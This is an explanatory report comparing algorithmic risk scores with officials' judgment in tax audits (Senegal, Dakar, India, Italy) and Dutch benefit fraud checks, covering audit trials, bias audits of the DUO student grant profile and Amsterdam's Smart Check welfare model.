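Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formal criteria. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) describes this discretion as a trade-off between inspectors' private information and the risk of misjudgment, bias and corruption.

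In 2018 Senegal's tax administration began using a formula to select about half of the yearly audit programme in participating offices. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built the formula, which was a points-based score rather than a learned model. They first combined each firm's declarations for value added tax (VAT), corporate income tax and payroll tax with third-party data, meaning records from outside the firm. These included customs records, state payments to suppliers and, in later years, lists of transactions between firms.

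The formula used two kinds of warning sign, discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and someone else's record. If a firm declares sales of 60 million CFA francs but state agencies report paying it 100 million, the declaration is almost certainly incomplete. An anomaly is a figure that is unusual for firms of similar size in the same sector, such as a very low profit margin. It may be a sign of evasion, but the firm may also have had a bad year.

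The latest version of the risk score used four discrepancies and six anomalies. A firm received one to ten points for each discrepancy, depending on how large the discrepancy was, and one point for each anomaly on which it was in the most extreme tenth of firms. The researchers weighted each sign by how important they thought it was, giving discrepancies more weight. They added up the results over four years of declarations, counting recent years slightly more.

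The formula was kept simple partly so that inspectors could understand why it had selected a firm, and partly because there were few digitised records of past audits to train a machine-learning model on. An early machine-learning version predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators did.

### How the cases reached inspectors

Inspectors proposed their cases before seeing the formula's choices, according to the trial's registration, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr's *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2018). The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took the same number from the top. A committee removed some firms from the lists, mainly recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies.

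The programme included full and short audits. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. In a short audit, one inspector works from the office. In 2018 the programme had 317 full audits and 798 short ones. Inspectors and the formula each selected about half of the full audits. For short audits, the researchers also selected some firms at random. They randomly assigned the formula's short audits and the random ones to individual inspectors.

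The same inspectors carried out all the audits, and they knew which cases they had not chosen themselves. Their spreadsheets labelled these cases "New methods", whether the formula had selected them or they had been picked at random. The head of the tax administration told staff to follow a set order that mixed the kinds of case, but the researchers could not enforce it. Inspectors' pay and promotion rules stayed the same, so the trial gave them no new reason to work on cases they had not chosen.

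### Fewer audits and less evasion found

Audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and they detected 47% less evasion, according to the revised abstract in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). An earlier version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), reported 18 points and 89%.

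The revised abstract does not explain why the estimate of lost evasion fell by almost half. Neither does a World Bank check by Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, which confirmed that the code reproduces the paper's main tables and figures. The researchers may have changed how they measured evasion. The registration listed six measures, including logarithms and a similar transformation that can handle zeros. When many audits find nothing, such measures can give very different percentages from the same data. But this is a guess, and a correction to the data could also explain the change.

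The estimate had already changed once. In the January 2022 version, inspectors found statistically similar amounts of evasion in the audits they started, whichever method had chosen the firm. That version used incomplete data on outcomes, which the researchers planned to replace with records digitised by hand. In every version, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the formula selected. The finding that inspectors detected less evasion in those audits is newer, and the size of the difference is much less certain.

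The 47% shortfall may partly reflect audits that never took place. In the 2022 version's counts for 2018 to 2020, inspectors started 57% of the full audits they had chosen. If the rate for the formula's audits was 17 percentage points lower, it was 40%, which means about 30% fewer audits. If the 47% figure counts an audit that never took place as finding nothing, the missing audits account for most of the shortfall, and the formula's audits that did take place found about 24% less evasion each. If the figure compares only audits that took place, the formula's half of the programme found about 63% less evasion in total.

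### Better targets or neglected ones?

Inspectors may have chosen better targets than the formula did, in which case the tax administration should leave selection to them. But if they instead neglected targets they had not chosen, the trial would provide little evidence about how good the formula's choices were.

The inspectors chose different firms from the formula, and theirs declared 50% to 80% more revenue on average. In the 2019 programme, inspectors almost never chose a firm with declared turnover below 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000), whereas the formula treated low declared sales as a sign of risk and selected some of these firms. Larger firms can owe more tax, so they are sensible targets if the aim is revenue. But the 2022 results showed no clear difference in the evasion found as a share of turnover, so an administration that mainly wanted to catch the firms that cheat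 most for their size would have less reason to prefer the inspectors' choices.

But firm size does not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the formula selected. Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors were less likely to start these audits at almost every level of turnover. In a 2024 talk abstract, Brockmeyer reported that differences in recorded characteristics could not explain the gap. Inspectors might still have known something unrecorded, such as that a firm had closed or kept unusable accounts. They might also have preferred cases they had already thought about, or resented having a formula choose for them.

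The short audits help separate the two explanations because they included the random cases. The table gives the 2022 estimates as percentage-point differences from the inspectors' own cases of the same type.

| Cases | Likelihood of starting the audit | Likelihood of finding evasion, once started |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits chosen by the formula | −11.7 | −3.6 |
| Short audits chosen by the formula | −1.6 | −8.2 |
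| Short audits chosen at random | −1.6 | −15.0 |

Inspectors started the formula's short audits about as often as their own but found evasion in them less often, which suggests that inspectors were better at choosing cases. Resentment of the formula is unlikely to explain the difference, because inspectors could not tell from the label which of these cases the formula had chosen. The formula still seems to have done better than chance. Inspectors found evasion in its cases about seven percentage points more often than in randomly chosen ones, though the margins of error are wide.

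Neglect seems to explain the results for full audits better. Inspectors started far fewer of the full audits chosen by the formula, but were only slightly less likely to find evasion in the ones they did start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A full audit takes a team much longer, so the team gains more by avoiding one that looks unpromising.

An inspector can also neglect a case after starting it. In the 2019 programme, inspectors spent an average of 41 days on cases they had chosen and 19 days on cases selected by the formula. Larger firms take longer to audit, but inspectors may also have searched harder where they expected to find evasion. If so, they missed some evasion in the shorter audits of firms selected by the formula.

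Inspectors seem to have skipped the formula's cases mostly when it had little data on the firm. For full audits of firms with no third-party records, they were 17 percentage points less likely to start the formula's cases than their own. For firms with such records, the gap was only about one point. Among the full audits they started, inspectors found evasion about 10 points more often in the formula's cases than in their own if the firm had third-party records, and 11 points less often if it did not, so skipping the formula's cases without records may have been good judgment.

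The evidence supports a mix of both explanations. Nobody knows what the audits that never happened would have found, which is the selective labels problem again. A cleaner trial would hide who had chosen each firm, give inspectors some cases chosen by colleagues, and control the order of work more strictly. Almost half of the full audits that inspectors started between 2018 and 2020, and nearly three-quarters of the short ones, were not on the yearly programme.

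For some short audits, the researchers randomly gave inspectors the main warning signs, or those signs plus the firm's data in a readable spreadsheet. This made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start the audit, perhaps because it saved them some preparation, but did not detectably improve what they found.

### Cost, corruption and a learned model

The formula's audits were less cost-effective in the revised results, although Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract reported that they were faster and needed less staff time. Both findings can be true, because an audit that takes half as long but finds a third as much uncovers less per day of work.

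The formula did not reduce corruption either. The researchers surveyed about 750 firms around Dakar and had registered a plan to ask about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. Choosing firms by formula could reduce corruption by stopping inspectors from sparing friends or threatening a firm with an audit. But in Senegal the same inspectors still decided what to look for and how much to demand. After a first notice, the firm can reply and the inspector can lower the claim. In full audits by the office for doctors, lawyers and other regulated professions, the final claim averaged 57% of the first one. Many of these reductions were probably justified, but a dishonest inspector could lower a claim in return for a bribe whether the formula or an inspector had chosen the firm.

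A more sophisticated model would have helped only moderately, according to a simulation described in the *README* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025). The simulation used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers attribute the limited gain to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the shortage of data. Third-party records covered only about 28% of taxpayers, and a better model cannot reveal a sale that neither the firm nor anyone else has reported.

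### Property values in Dakar

Another experiment in Senegal, with one of the same researchers, found that formulas did much better than officials. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied the property tax in Dakar. An owner's bill depends on the rent the property earns or could earn in a year. Few rents or sales are on record, so officials had been estimating values on the spot.

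The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing about 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one group, officials valued properties by asking residents about rents or using their own judgment. In the other, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and the state of the fence, and software calculated a value that the officials did not see. The researchers also tested a formula that needed no information from the officials. It used the neighbourhood, the building's ground area from satellite images and the number of floors, which came from professional assessors. Most of the work took place between June 2021 and April 2023.

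Licensed assessors had valued 2,289 of the properties, so the researchers could check each method against their valuations. The table shows the average error in either direction, in millions of CFA francs. It also shows the typical tax bill as a share of the assessor's value, for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of properties.

| Method | Average error | Tax rate, cheapest fifth | Tax rate, most expensive fifth |
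|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | 8.5 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula using officials' entries | 4.7 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula without officials' entries | 3.7 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Assessors' values | – | 4.4% | 8.6% |

The formula with officials' entries cut the average error by 45%, and the formula without them cut it by 56%. Officials greatly undervalued expensive properties, so their owners faced a lower tax rate than the owners of cheap ones. A bill also depended heavily on which official had visited. Differences between officials accounted for 34% of the variation in errors when they used their discretion, but only 9% when they just entered the property's features.

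The formula that used officials' entries should have been more accurate, because its typical error was 31% when the assessors recorded the features, compared with 35% for the formula without them. But in the field, officials entered some features wrongly, especially the type of cladding, which had six categories. Their mistakes therefore still affected the results, even though they no longer made the final decision. The same could happen with a court checklist if the person who fills it in miscounts a defendant's convictions.

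Officials seem to have undervalued properties because they did not know the properties' value. They undervalued expensive properties just as much in a test where they judged photographs and nobody could bribe them. However, they also favored retired owners. In the same test, they valued a property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, although retired owners in Dakar did not have lower incomes or cheaper properties.

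The assessors' values were used both to build the formulas and to judge them, so a formula that copied the assessors' mistakes would look accurate. Knebelmann and colleagues tested the formulas on properties they had left out when building them, and also rebuilt them using values from a survey of owners. The formulas still outperformed the officials. These checks rule out the possibility that the formulas had only memorised the answers, but not an error shared by the assessors across the city, because their values remained the standard. For properties that were entirely rented out, the assessors' values had a correlation of 0.74 with the rents recorded in the census, which suggests that any such error was not severe enough to reverse the result.

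### Why formulas did better with property than with audits

Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences between the experiments. They had known values for 4,916 properties when they built their formulas, while the audit formula relied on the researchers' judgment about which warning signs mattered. Dakar's 268 property officials were also less skilled than the audit inspectors. The officials were temporary staff with four days of training, whereas the inspectors were specialists who knew their sectors.

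Valuing a property is also simpler than detecting tax evasion. Location and size explain most of the differences in value, and the owner cannot easily hide either. Firms that evade tax hide it on purpose, which distorts their declarations. An inspector who hears that a shop is always full may know more about its sales than its tax returns show.

A fourth difference is that the software filled in the property formula's value automatically, whereas an audit score only suggests where to look, and someone still has to spend days or months looking. The property experiment compared a formula with officials, while the audit trial compared two lists of work for the same officials, who preferred one of them.

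Even in Dakar, officials had some useful information that the formulas lacked. They were less likely than the formulas to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they came closer to the formulas' accuracy when a property was rented or they had met the owner. The researchers suggest letting officials keep their discretion over the cheapest fifth of properties if the government especially wants to avoid overcharging people there.

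### Fake firms in India

The Indian study concerned firms that exist only on paper. Under VAT, a business pays tax on its sales but deducts the tax it has already paid on its purchases. If the rate is 10%, a business with sales of 100 and purchases of 60 owes 10 minus 6, or 4. If it buys a fake receipt for another 30 of purchases, it deducts 3 more and owes only 1. The firm that issued the receipt should pay the missing 3 but never does, and by the time an official visits, there may be nothing at its address. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cite media estimates that such firms had cost Delhi alone about $300 million.

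Visiting a firm is a reliable way to check whether it exists, but tax departments lack the staff to visit them all. According to ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, inspections were sporadic, and officials had to search the available information by hand to identify suspects. A model that ranked firms by suspicion could therefore save a lot of work.

In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns from one Indian state, then used it to choose firms for inspection. The model identified fake firms accurately, both in tests on past data and when inspectors visited the firms.

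The researchers also withheld a random selection of the suspicious firms from inspection. Without this comparison group, they could have mistaken the department's ordinary work for an effect of the model. For example, if the department later cancels the registrations of 40 out of 100 suspicious firms that inspectors visited and 37 out of 100 equally suspicious firms that they did not visit, the inspections account for only about three cancellations.

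The actual inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the amount of tax recovered. The trial may have missed a small effect, but it shows that a high rate of correct identifications was a poor guide to what the department would gain.

Barwahwala and colleagues, who studied the department's procedures closely, give two reasons. One is selection bias, a version of the selective labels problem. *Who's bogus?* (2018), which describes a similar model for Delhi, explains that a firm nobody has caught may be either fake or legitimate. A model trained on such records learns to recognize firms like those already caught, so it may be best at finding firms that officials would soon have cancelled anyway.

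The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes a related problem with the models, which were trained on stand-ins for fraud that did not closely match violations the department could act on. For example, a firm missing from its registered address may have sold fake receipts, or it may have moved or gone out of business. Even if the model correctly predicted that the firm would be missing, officials might have no fraud case to bring.

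The other reason is that the model fit poorly with the department's existing procedures. After an inspector's visit, other staff have to turn the report into a case and pursue it before the department can cancel a registration or collect any money. The International Growth Centre reports that audit teams lacked the resources and smooth procedures to follow through. In Senegal, officials often failed to start the cases a score had selected, whereas in India inspectors made the visits but later steps seem to have limited the results.

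More staff and a faster procedure would help if officials were leaving good cases unfinished, but would achieve little if the model mostly found firms that the department was about to cancel or that had no money to recover. The study's main results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Ecuador's tax authority pursued the customers of fake firms, who still had businesses and money. The International Growth Centre reports that the identified customers paid back $20.6 million within three months, an increase of 81%. This suggests that a tax department could recover more by pursuing the businesses that used fake receipts than by visiting the empty addresses of the firms that issued them, although Ecuador was not testing a risk score and differs from India in other ways.

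### An Italian simulation

The most impressive estimate of how much a formula could improve tax audits comes from a simulation in Italy. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns and audits of all the country's sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an equal number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The International Growth Centre writes that the replacement "raised" detected evasion by 38%, which could suggest that the tax authority actually made the change.

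The Italian estimate is consistent with the Senegalese result. The Senegalese study compared the formula's top choices with firms that inspectors had chosen first, while the Italian simulation replaces only the weakest audits with the algorithm's choices. Inspectors could be better than a formula on average and still choose some firms that are hardly worth auditing. A tax authority might therefore gain from replacing a tenth of its audits even if it would lose by replacing half.

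However, the simulation assumes that inspectors would treat the new cases like the old ones. Suppose an audit programme detects 100 units of evasion, and the weakest tenth of its audits contributes 2. If replacing that tenth is to raise the total to 138, the new audits must detect 40. If inspectors carry out 30% fewer of the new audits, as the rough calculation for Senegal suggested, they detect 28 and the gain falls from 38 to 26. If they also find 24% less in each one because they search less carefully, they detect about 21 and the gain is 19, half the original estimate.

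Italian inspectors may be more willing than Senegalese ones to work on cases they did not choose, so these figures are only an illustration. Battaglini and colleagues developed a method for handling selective labels, but researchers cannot tell from past records how hard an inspector would work on a case an algorithm chose. A trial could measure this by giving a random group of tax offices the replacement cases the algorithm chose and comparing how much they eventually collected with what the other offices collected.

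## Benefit fraud checks in the Netherlands: childcare, student grants and Amsterdam

Benefit agencies, like tax offices, can check only a few of the people they pay, and many use risk scores to choose whom to check. Three such systems in the Netherlands became public controversies. For two of them, there is unusually good evidence on whether the score or the officials were more biased. In the student grant checks, the staff who chose whom to visit added more bias than the score did. In Amsterdam, caseworkers and a machine-learning model were biased in opposite directions.

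### Childcare benefits

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning model to rank applications by their estimated risk of mistakes or fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch.

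In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that the reviewing official received no information about why an application had scored high. Officials therefore couldn't limit their questions to the cause, such as an unusual number of childcare hours, and had to ask for everything. They could demand contracts, invoices and bank statements, and the authority could stop paying while it checked. Parents often did not learn which document was missing, so an incomplete reply could look like confirmation of the score.

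The repayment rules then made small errors very expensive. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportional rule would base the benefit on the €11,500 in proven payments, and the parent would owe back about €420. For years the tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing and reclaimed the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials could also refuse a payment plan to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

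Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The childcare benefits scandal brought down the government in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role" in it. That probably overstates the risk score's part, since officials could also stop benefits without scoring individual families. In 2017 the National Ombudsman described 232 families who lost their benefit after officials came to suspect the childcare agency they used.

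Officials checked some of the victims because of the score and others because of their own suspicions. In both cases, the repayment rule made a mistaken suspicion ruinous. Under a proportional rule, most wrongly suspected families would have owed little or nothing, though a family whose payments stopped during a check could still have fallen into debt. The repayment rule does not explain who came under suspicion. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch university's report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that the authority's approach to fraud hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder. Both the model's use of nationality and the officials' choice of targets could have contributed to that.

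### The student grant profile

The evidence on student grants is much better because an auditor could follow a whole year's students through each step of the checks. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive about €200 a month more in grants, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some students claimed the larger grant by registering at another address while still living at home. In 2011 a government minister estimated that this cost tens of millions of euros a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

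From 2012 to 2023, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays student grants, used a points-based score to help decide which students' addresses to check. It stopped after journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended in fraud cases and found that 367 of the 376 had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an audit from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, which published it as *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias") in 2024.

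The profile used three kinds of fact: type of education, age, and distance between the student's address and the parents'. The formula was

risk score = E × (D + M).

D is the number of points given in a table of ages and distances. Younger students get more points and, broadly, so do those living close to their parents. M adds points based on the student's age when they left home and when they moved to their current address. E is a multiplier for the type of education. It was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities.

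Scores ran from 0 to 180. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the cutoffs: 80 or more meant "very high" risk, 60 to 79 "high" and 40 to 59 "average", with two categories below that. Students whose parents' address was unknown scored 0 and went into a separate "unknown" category. Suppose two students have the same age, distance and housing history, which together are worth 70 points. The student at the lowest vocational level would score 84, a "very high" risk, while the one at a research university would score 56, an "average" risk.

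The factors came from what staff called experience and common sense, and the weights from a 2010 study of 934 students. Nobody recorded how DUO had chosen those students. If staff had picked them because they already looked suspicious, the weights may just have reflected those suspicions.

### Choosing whom to visit

A DUO employee used the risk scores to choose which students would receive a home visit. DUO divided the students by region and gave the employee a list with each student's score, name, sex, date of birth, address, course and parents' addresses. The employee first removed certain students, including couples, single parents and residents of student houses, then worked down the list, in principle from the highest score. The number of students chosen depended on the capacity of the outside firms that carried out the visits.

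Employees could depart from the order of the scores. In the three highest risk categories, their instructions were to select students registered near their parents, with a family that had small children, with elderly people who were not relatives, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. A young student living with relatives could also move up the list. DutchNews.nl points out that a student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to the larger grant.

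DUO held no data on students' origins. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to measure the share of students with a non-European migration background at each step. Students count as having this background if they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. The figures cover students who were receiving the grant in February 2014.

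| Step | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high or very high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff, outcome known | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| No violation found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Violation found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The profile was biased against students with a non-European background, who were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. This was mainly because they were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents. Age narrowed the gap slightly, since they were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points.

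Manual selection then increased the bias. Staff saw the same high-risk label for 42,800 students, but they picked about 12% of those with a non-European background and about 2% of the rest, based on the audit's counts. Algorithm Audit calculates that high-risk students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as high-risk students of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students, the ratio was 1.8.

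Differences in score within the high-risk group cannot explain most of the overrepresentation of students with a non-European background among those staff picked. If staff had picked at random from the "very high" category alone, 43.5% of those chosen would have had a non-European background. Among the high-risk students they actually picked, the share was 73.9%.

The 2019 figures show the difference between the profile's effect and the staff's even more clearly. By then, most students in higher education no longer qualified for the grant, so recipients were mainly vocational students. About 39% of recipients had a non-European background, compared with 37.7% of those the profile rated high-risk, so the profile barely changed the share. Among the students staff selected, it was 69.1%.

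The profile's overall 2019 figure hides two opposite effects. Children of non-European migrants still got high-risk ratings more often than others. Students who were migrants themselves often had parents with no known address, so they went into the "unknown" category instead.

### Why staff added to the bias

Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual employees caused the difference, but it did not investigate the cause. An obvious possible cause is the instruction to staff to look for students living near their parents, because the profile had already counted that distance. A student could therefore rank higher because of distance and then be picked from the list for the same reason.

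The earlier audit tried to show this with averages. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be selected for a visit. Algorithm Audit calls this a strong overreaction by staff. This evidence is weaker than it looks because DUO selected only about 1.3% of students. If an employee followed the scores exactly and selected only from the top of the list, a group with high scores would get a share of visits far out of proportion to its scores. Comparing students within the same risk category gives better evidence that staff themselves contributed to the disparity.

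Exempting student houses may also have affected who was selected. DUO stopped visiting them after checking 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 and finding little misuse. If students of Dutch origin are more likely to live in such houses, the exemption would have raised the share of other students on the list, even if everyone applied it fairly.

Staff could also see names, which often suggest a student's origin. Algorithm Audit proposes hiding names and showing only the facts relevant to the check. This would help if names influenced staff's choices, but it would not correct a bias that came from the instructions. An agency that hid names without changing the instructions might wrongly think it had solved the problem.

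### More checks produce more recorded violations

Suppose an agency pays grants to two groups of 1,000 students, and 4% of each group break the rules. The agency visits 200 randomly chosen students from the first group and 50 from the second. It finds eight violators in the first group and two in the second. The first group then accounts for 80% of recorded violators, although both groups break the rules at the same rate.

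This is another case of selective labels, and it creates a feedback loop if the agency uses the records to decide whom to visit next. Employees would come to believe that the first group always cheats, and a model trained on the records would give people in that group higher risk scores. The extra visits would then find more violations, which would seem to justify targeting that group.

At DUO, the feedback loop could not have worked through yearly changes to the formula, because the agency considered changing the profile in 2015 but left it as it was. Earlier checks may still have influenced the original weights and, through staff experience, the choice of visits. The audits describe this danger but could not measure it.

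More checks only partly explain the 2014 figures, although Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of violations found among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. These students received about 63% of the visits but made up 86% of the violators. If visits had found violations equally often in every group, the two shares would have been the same. The counts imply that about 60% of the visits to these students ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of the visits to everyone else.

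A memo to the education minister, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), lists three possible reasons for the difference. The earlier over-selection may have magnified it, the outside firms may have been biased during the visits, or these students may have misused the grant more often. The memo adds that the consultancy PwC, using a different method, had mostly found no further distortion at the visits.

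Differences in risk rating could explain some of the gap. Among the students whom staff selected, about 41% of those without a non-European background had a low-risk rating, compared with about 8% of those with a non-European background. If the profile had any predictive value, visits to the first group would turn up less misuse for that reason alone.

The 60% success rate describes the students staff chose to visit and gives little information about the group as a whole, so it doesn't by itself show that staff were visiting the right people. It also depends on whether the firms judged the same evidence in the same way at every address, which nobody has tested. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong, and about 700 of them did.

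Random checks of enough students would show how often each group misuses the grant. DUO found 14 violations among 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 11 among 293 in 2017, but these samples are far too small to compare groups by origin. The agency would need roughly 750 students in each group to have a good chance of telling a misuse rate of 3% from one of 6%.

The samples do show that the process as a whole was effective at finding misuse. Random checks found violations in 3.6% of cases in the 2014 sample and 3.8% in the 2017 sample, while the normal process found them in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. It is less clear that this was because of the score. In the 2014 sample, 7 of 49 students rated high-risk had broken the rules, compared with 7 of 338 others. In the 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, 2 of 111 high-risk students had broken the rules, compared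 with 9 of 182 others. The high-risk group's lower rate could be due to chance.

Staff may therefore have learned little from the score about vocational students, yet about a third of the students they picked in 2019 were breaking the rules. The private information they used, such as who else lived at the address, probably helped them find these students. But selection by hand also introduced most of the bias. An agency that removed this step might reduce the bias but also find less fraud.

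### Apology, court ruling and compensation

The government apologised on 1 March 2024 for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. PwC had reached the same conclusion about the system, according to DutchNews.nl. The government conceded in answers to parliamentary questions that type of education had not been a justified criterion (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The data protection authority also found the profile discriminatory and therefore unlawful, the technology news site Computable reported.

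On 29 October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a control process that indirectly discriminates is invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. On 11 November the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most €6,100 each.

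Students had always been able to object to DUO's findings. In the four years the audit examined, between 79% and 85% of those who objected had a non-European background. Objections succeeded about equally often whatever the student's origin, so the objection procedure does not seem to have added any bias. But it could not remove bias from the choice of whom to visit, because DUO had already made that choice. A student can dispute the conclusion of a visit, but a single file does not show that similar students elsewhere were never visited.

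### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by testing for bias before it relied on a score. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. Investigators would still decide what to do about a flagged application.

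Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It could also learn from recent failures such as that of Rotterdam, which had suspended a welfare fraud model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

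Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The model, an explainable boosting machine, added up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff could see how much each one raised or lowered the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

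The city consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, whose objections led it to drop some facts about applicants, including age, from the scoring. The council still wanted the experiment stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was therefore disproportionate.

### Opposite biases

Before the model could affect anyone's benefits, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results. It is an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that the city allowed to test the system.

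The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center story reports that it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

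These results depend on what counts as bias. The table shows four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

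The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. In these data, applications from non-Dutch applicants more often warranted an investigation. When groups differ in that way, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on all the measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

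The past investigations were an imperfect guide because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city acknowledged that staff could disagree about what was "investigation worthy". The model could have learned a bias from those judgments, but its bias ran in the opposite direction to the caseworkers', so it had not simply copied theirs.

### Reweighting the data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom had applications worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The overall rate is 50%. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, each Western applicant counts as about 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Nationality then no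 longer predicts the outcome in the training data, so facts that happen to reveal nationality are less useful to the model.

After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared. The city had not tried to correct other differences, and at least one got worse. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The gap in how often a flag was a mistake also grew.

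### The 2023 pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers.

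The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, while the share of investigations that found a faulty application barely changed, so more people were investigated needlessly. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applications and 45% of the flags are justified. Then 38 or 39 people face a needless investigation. If a model flags 100 with the same success rate, 55 people do.

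One likely cause is the cutoff of 0.56. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, and probably the share that were mistaken.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied that summer may have differed from those in the earlier data. Chance can't be ruled out either, because a three-month pilot produces a limited number of wrong flags and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%.

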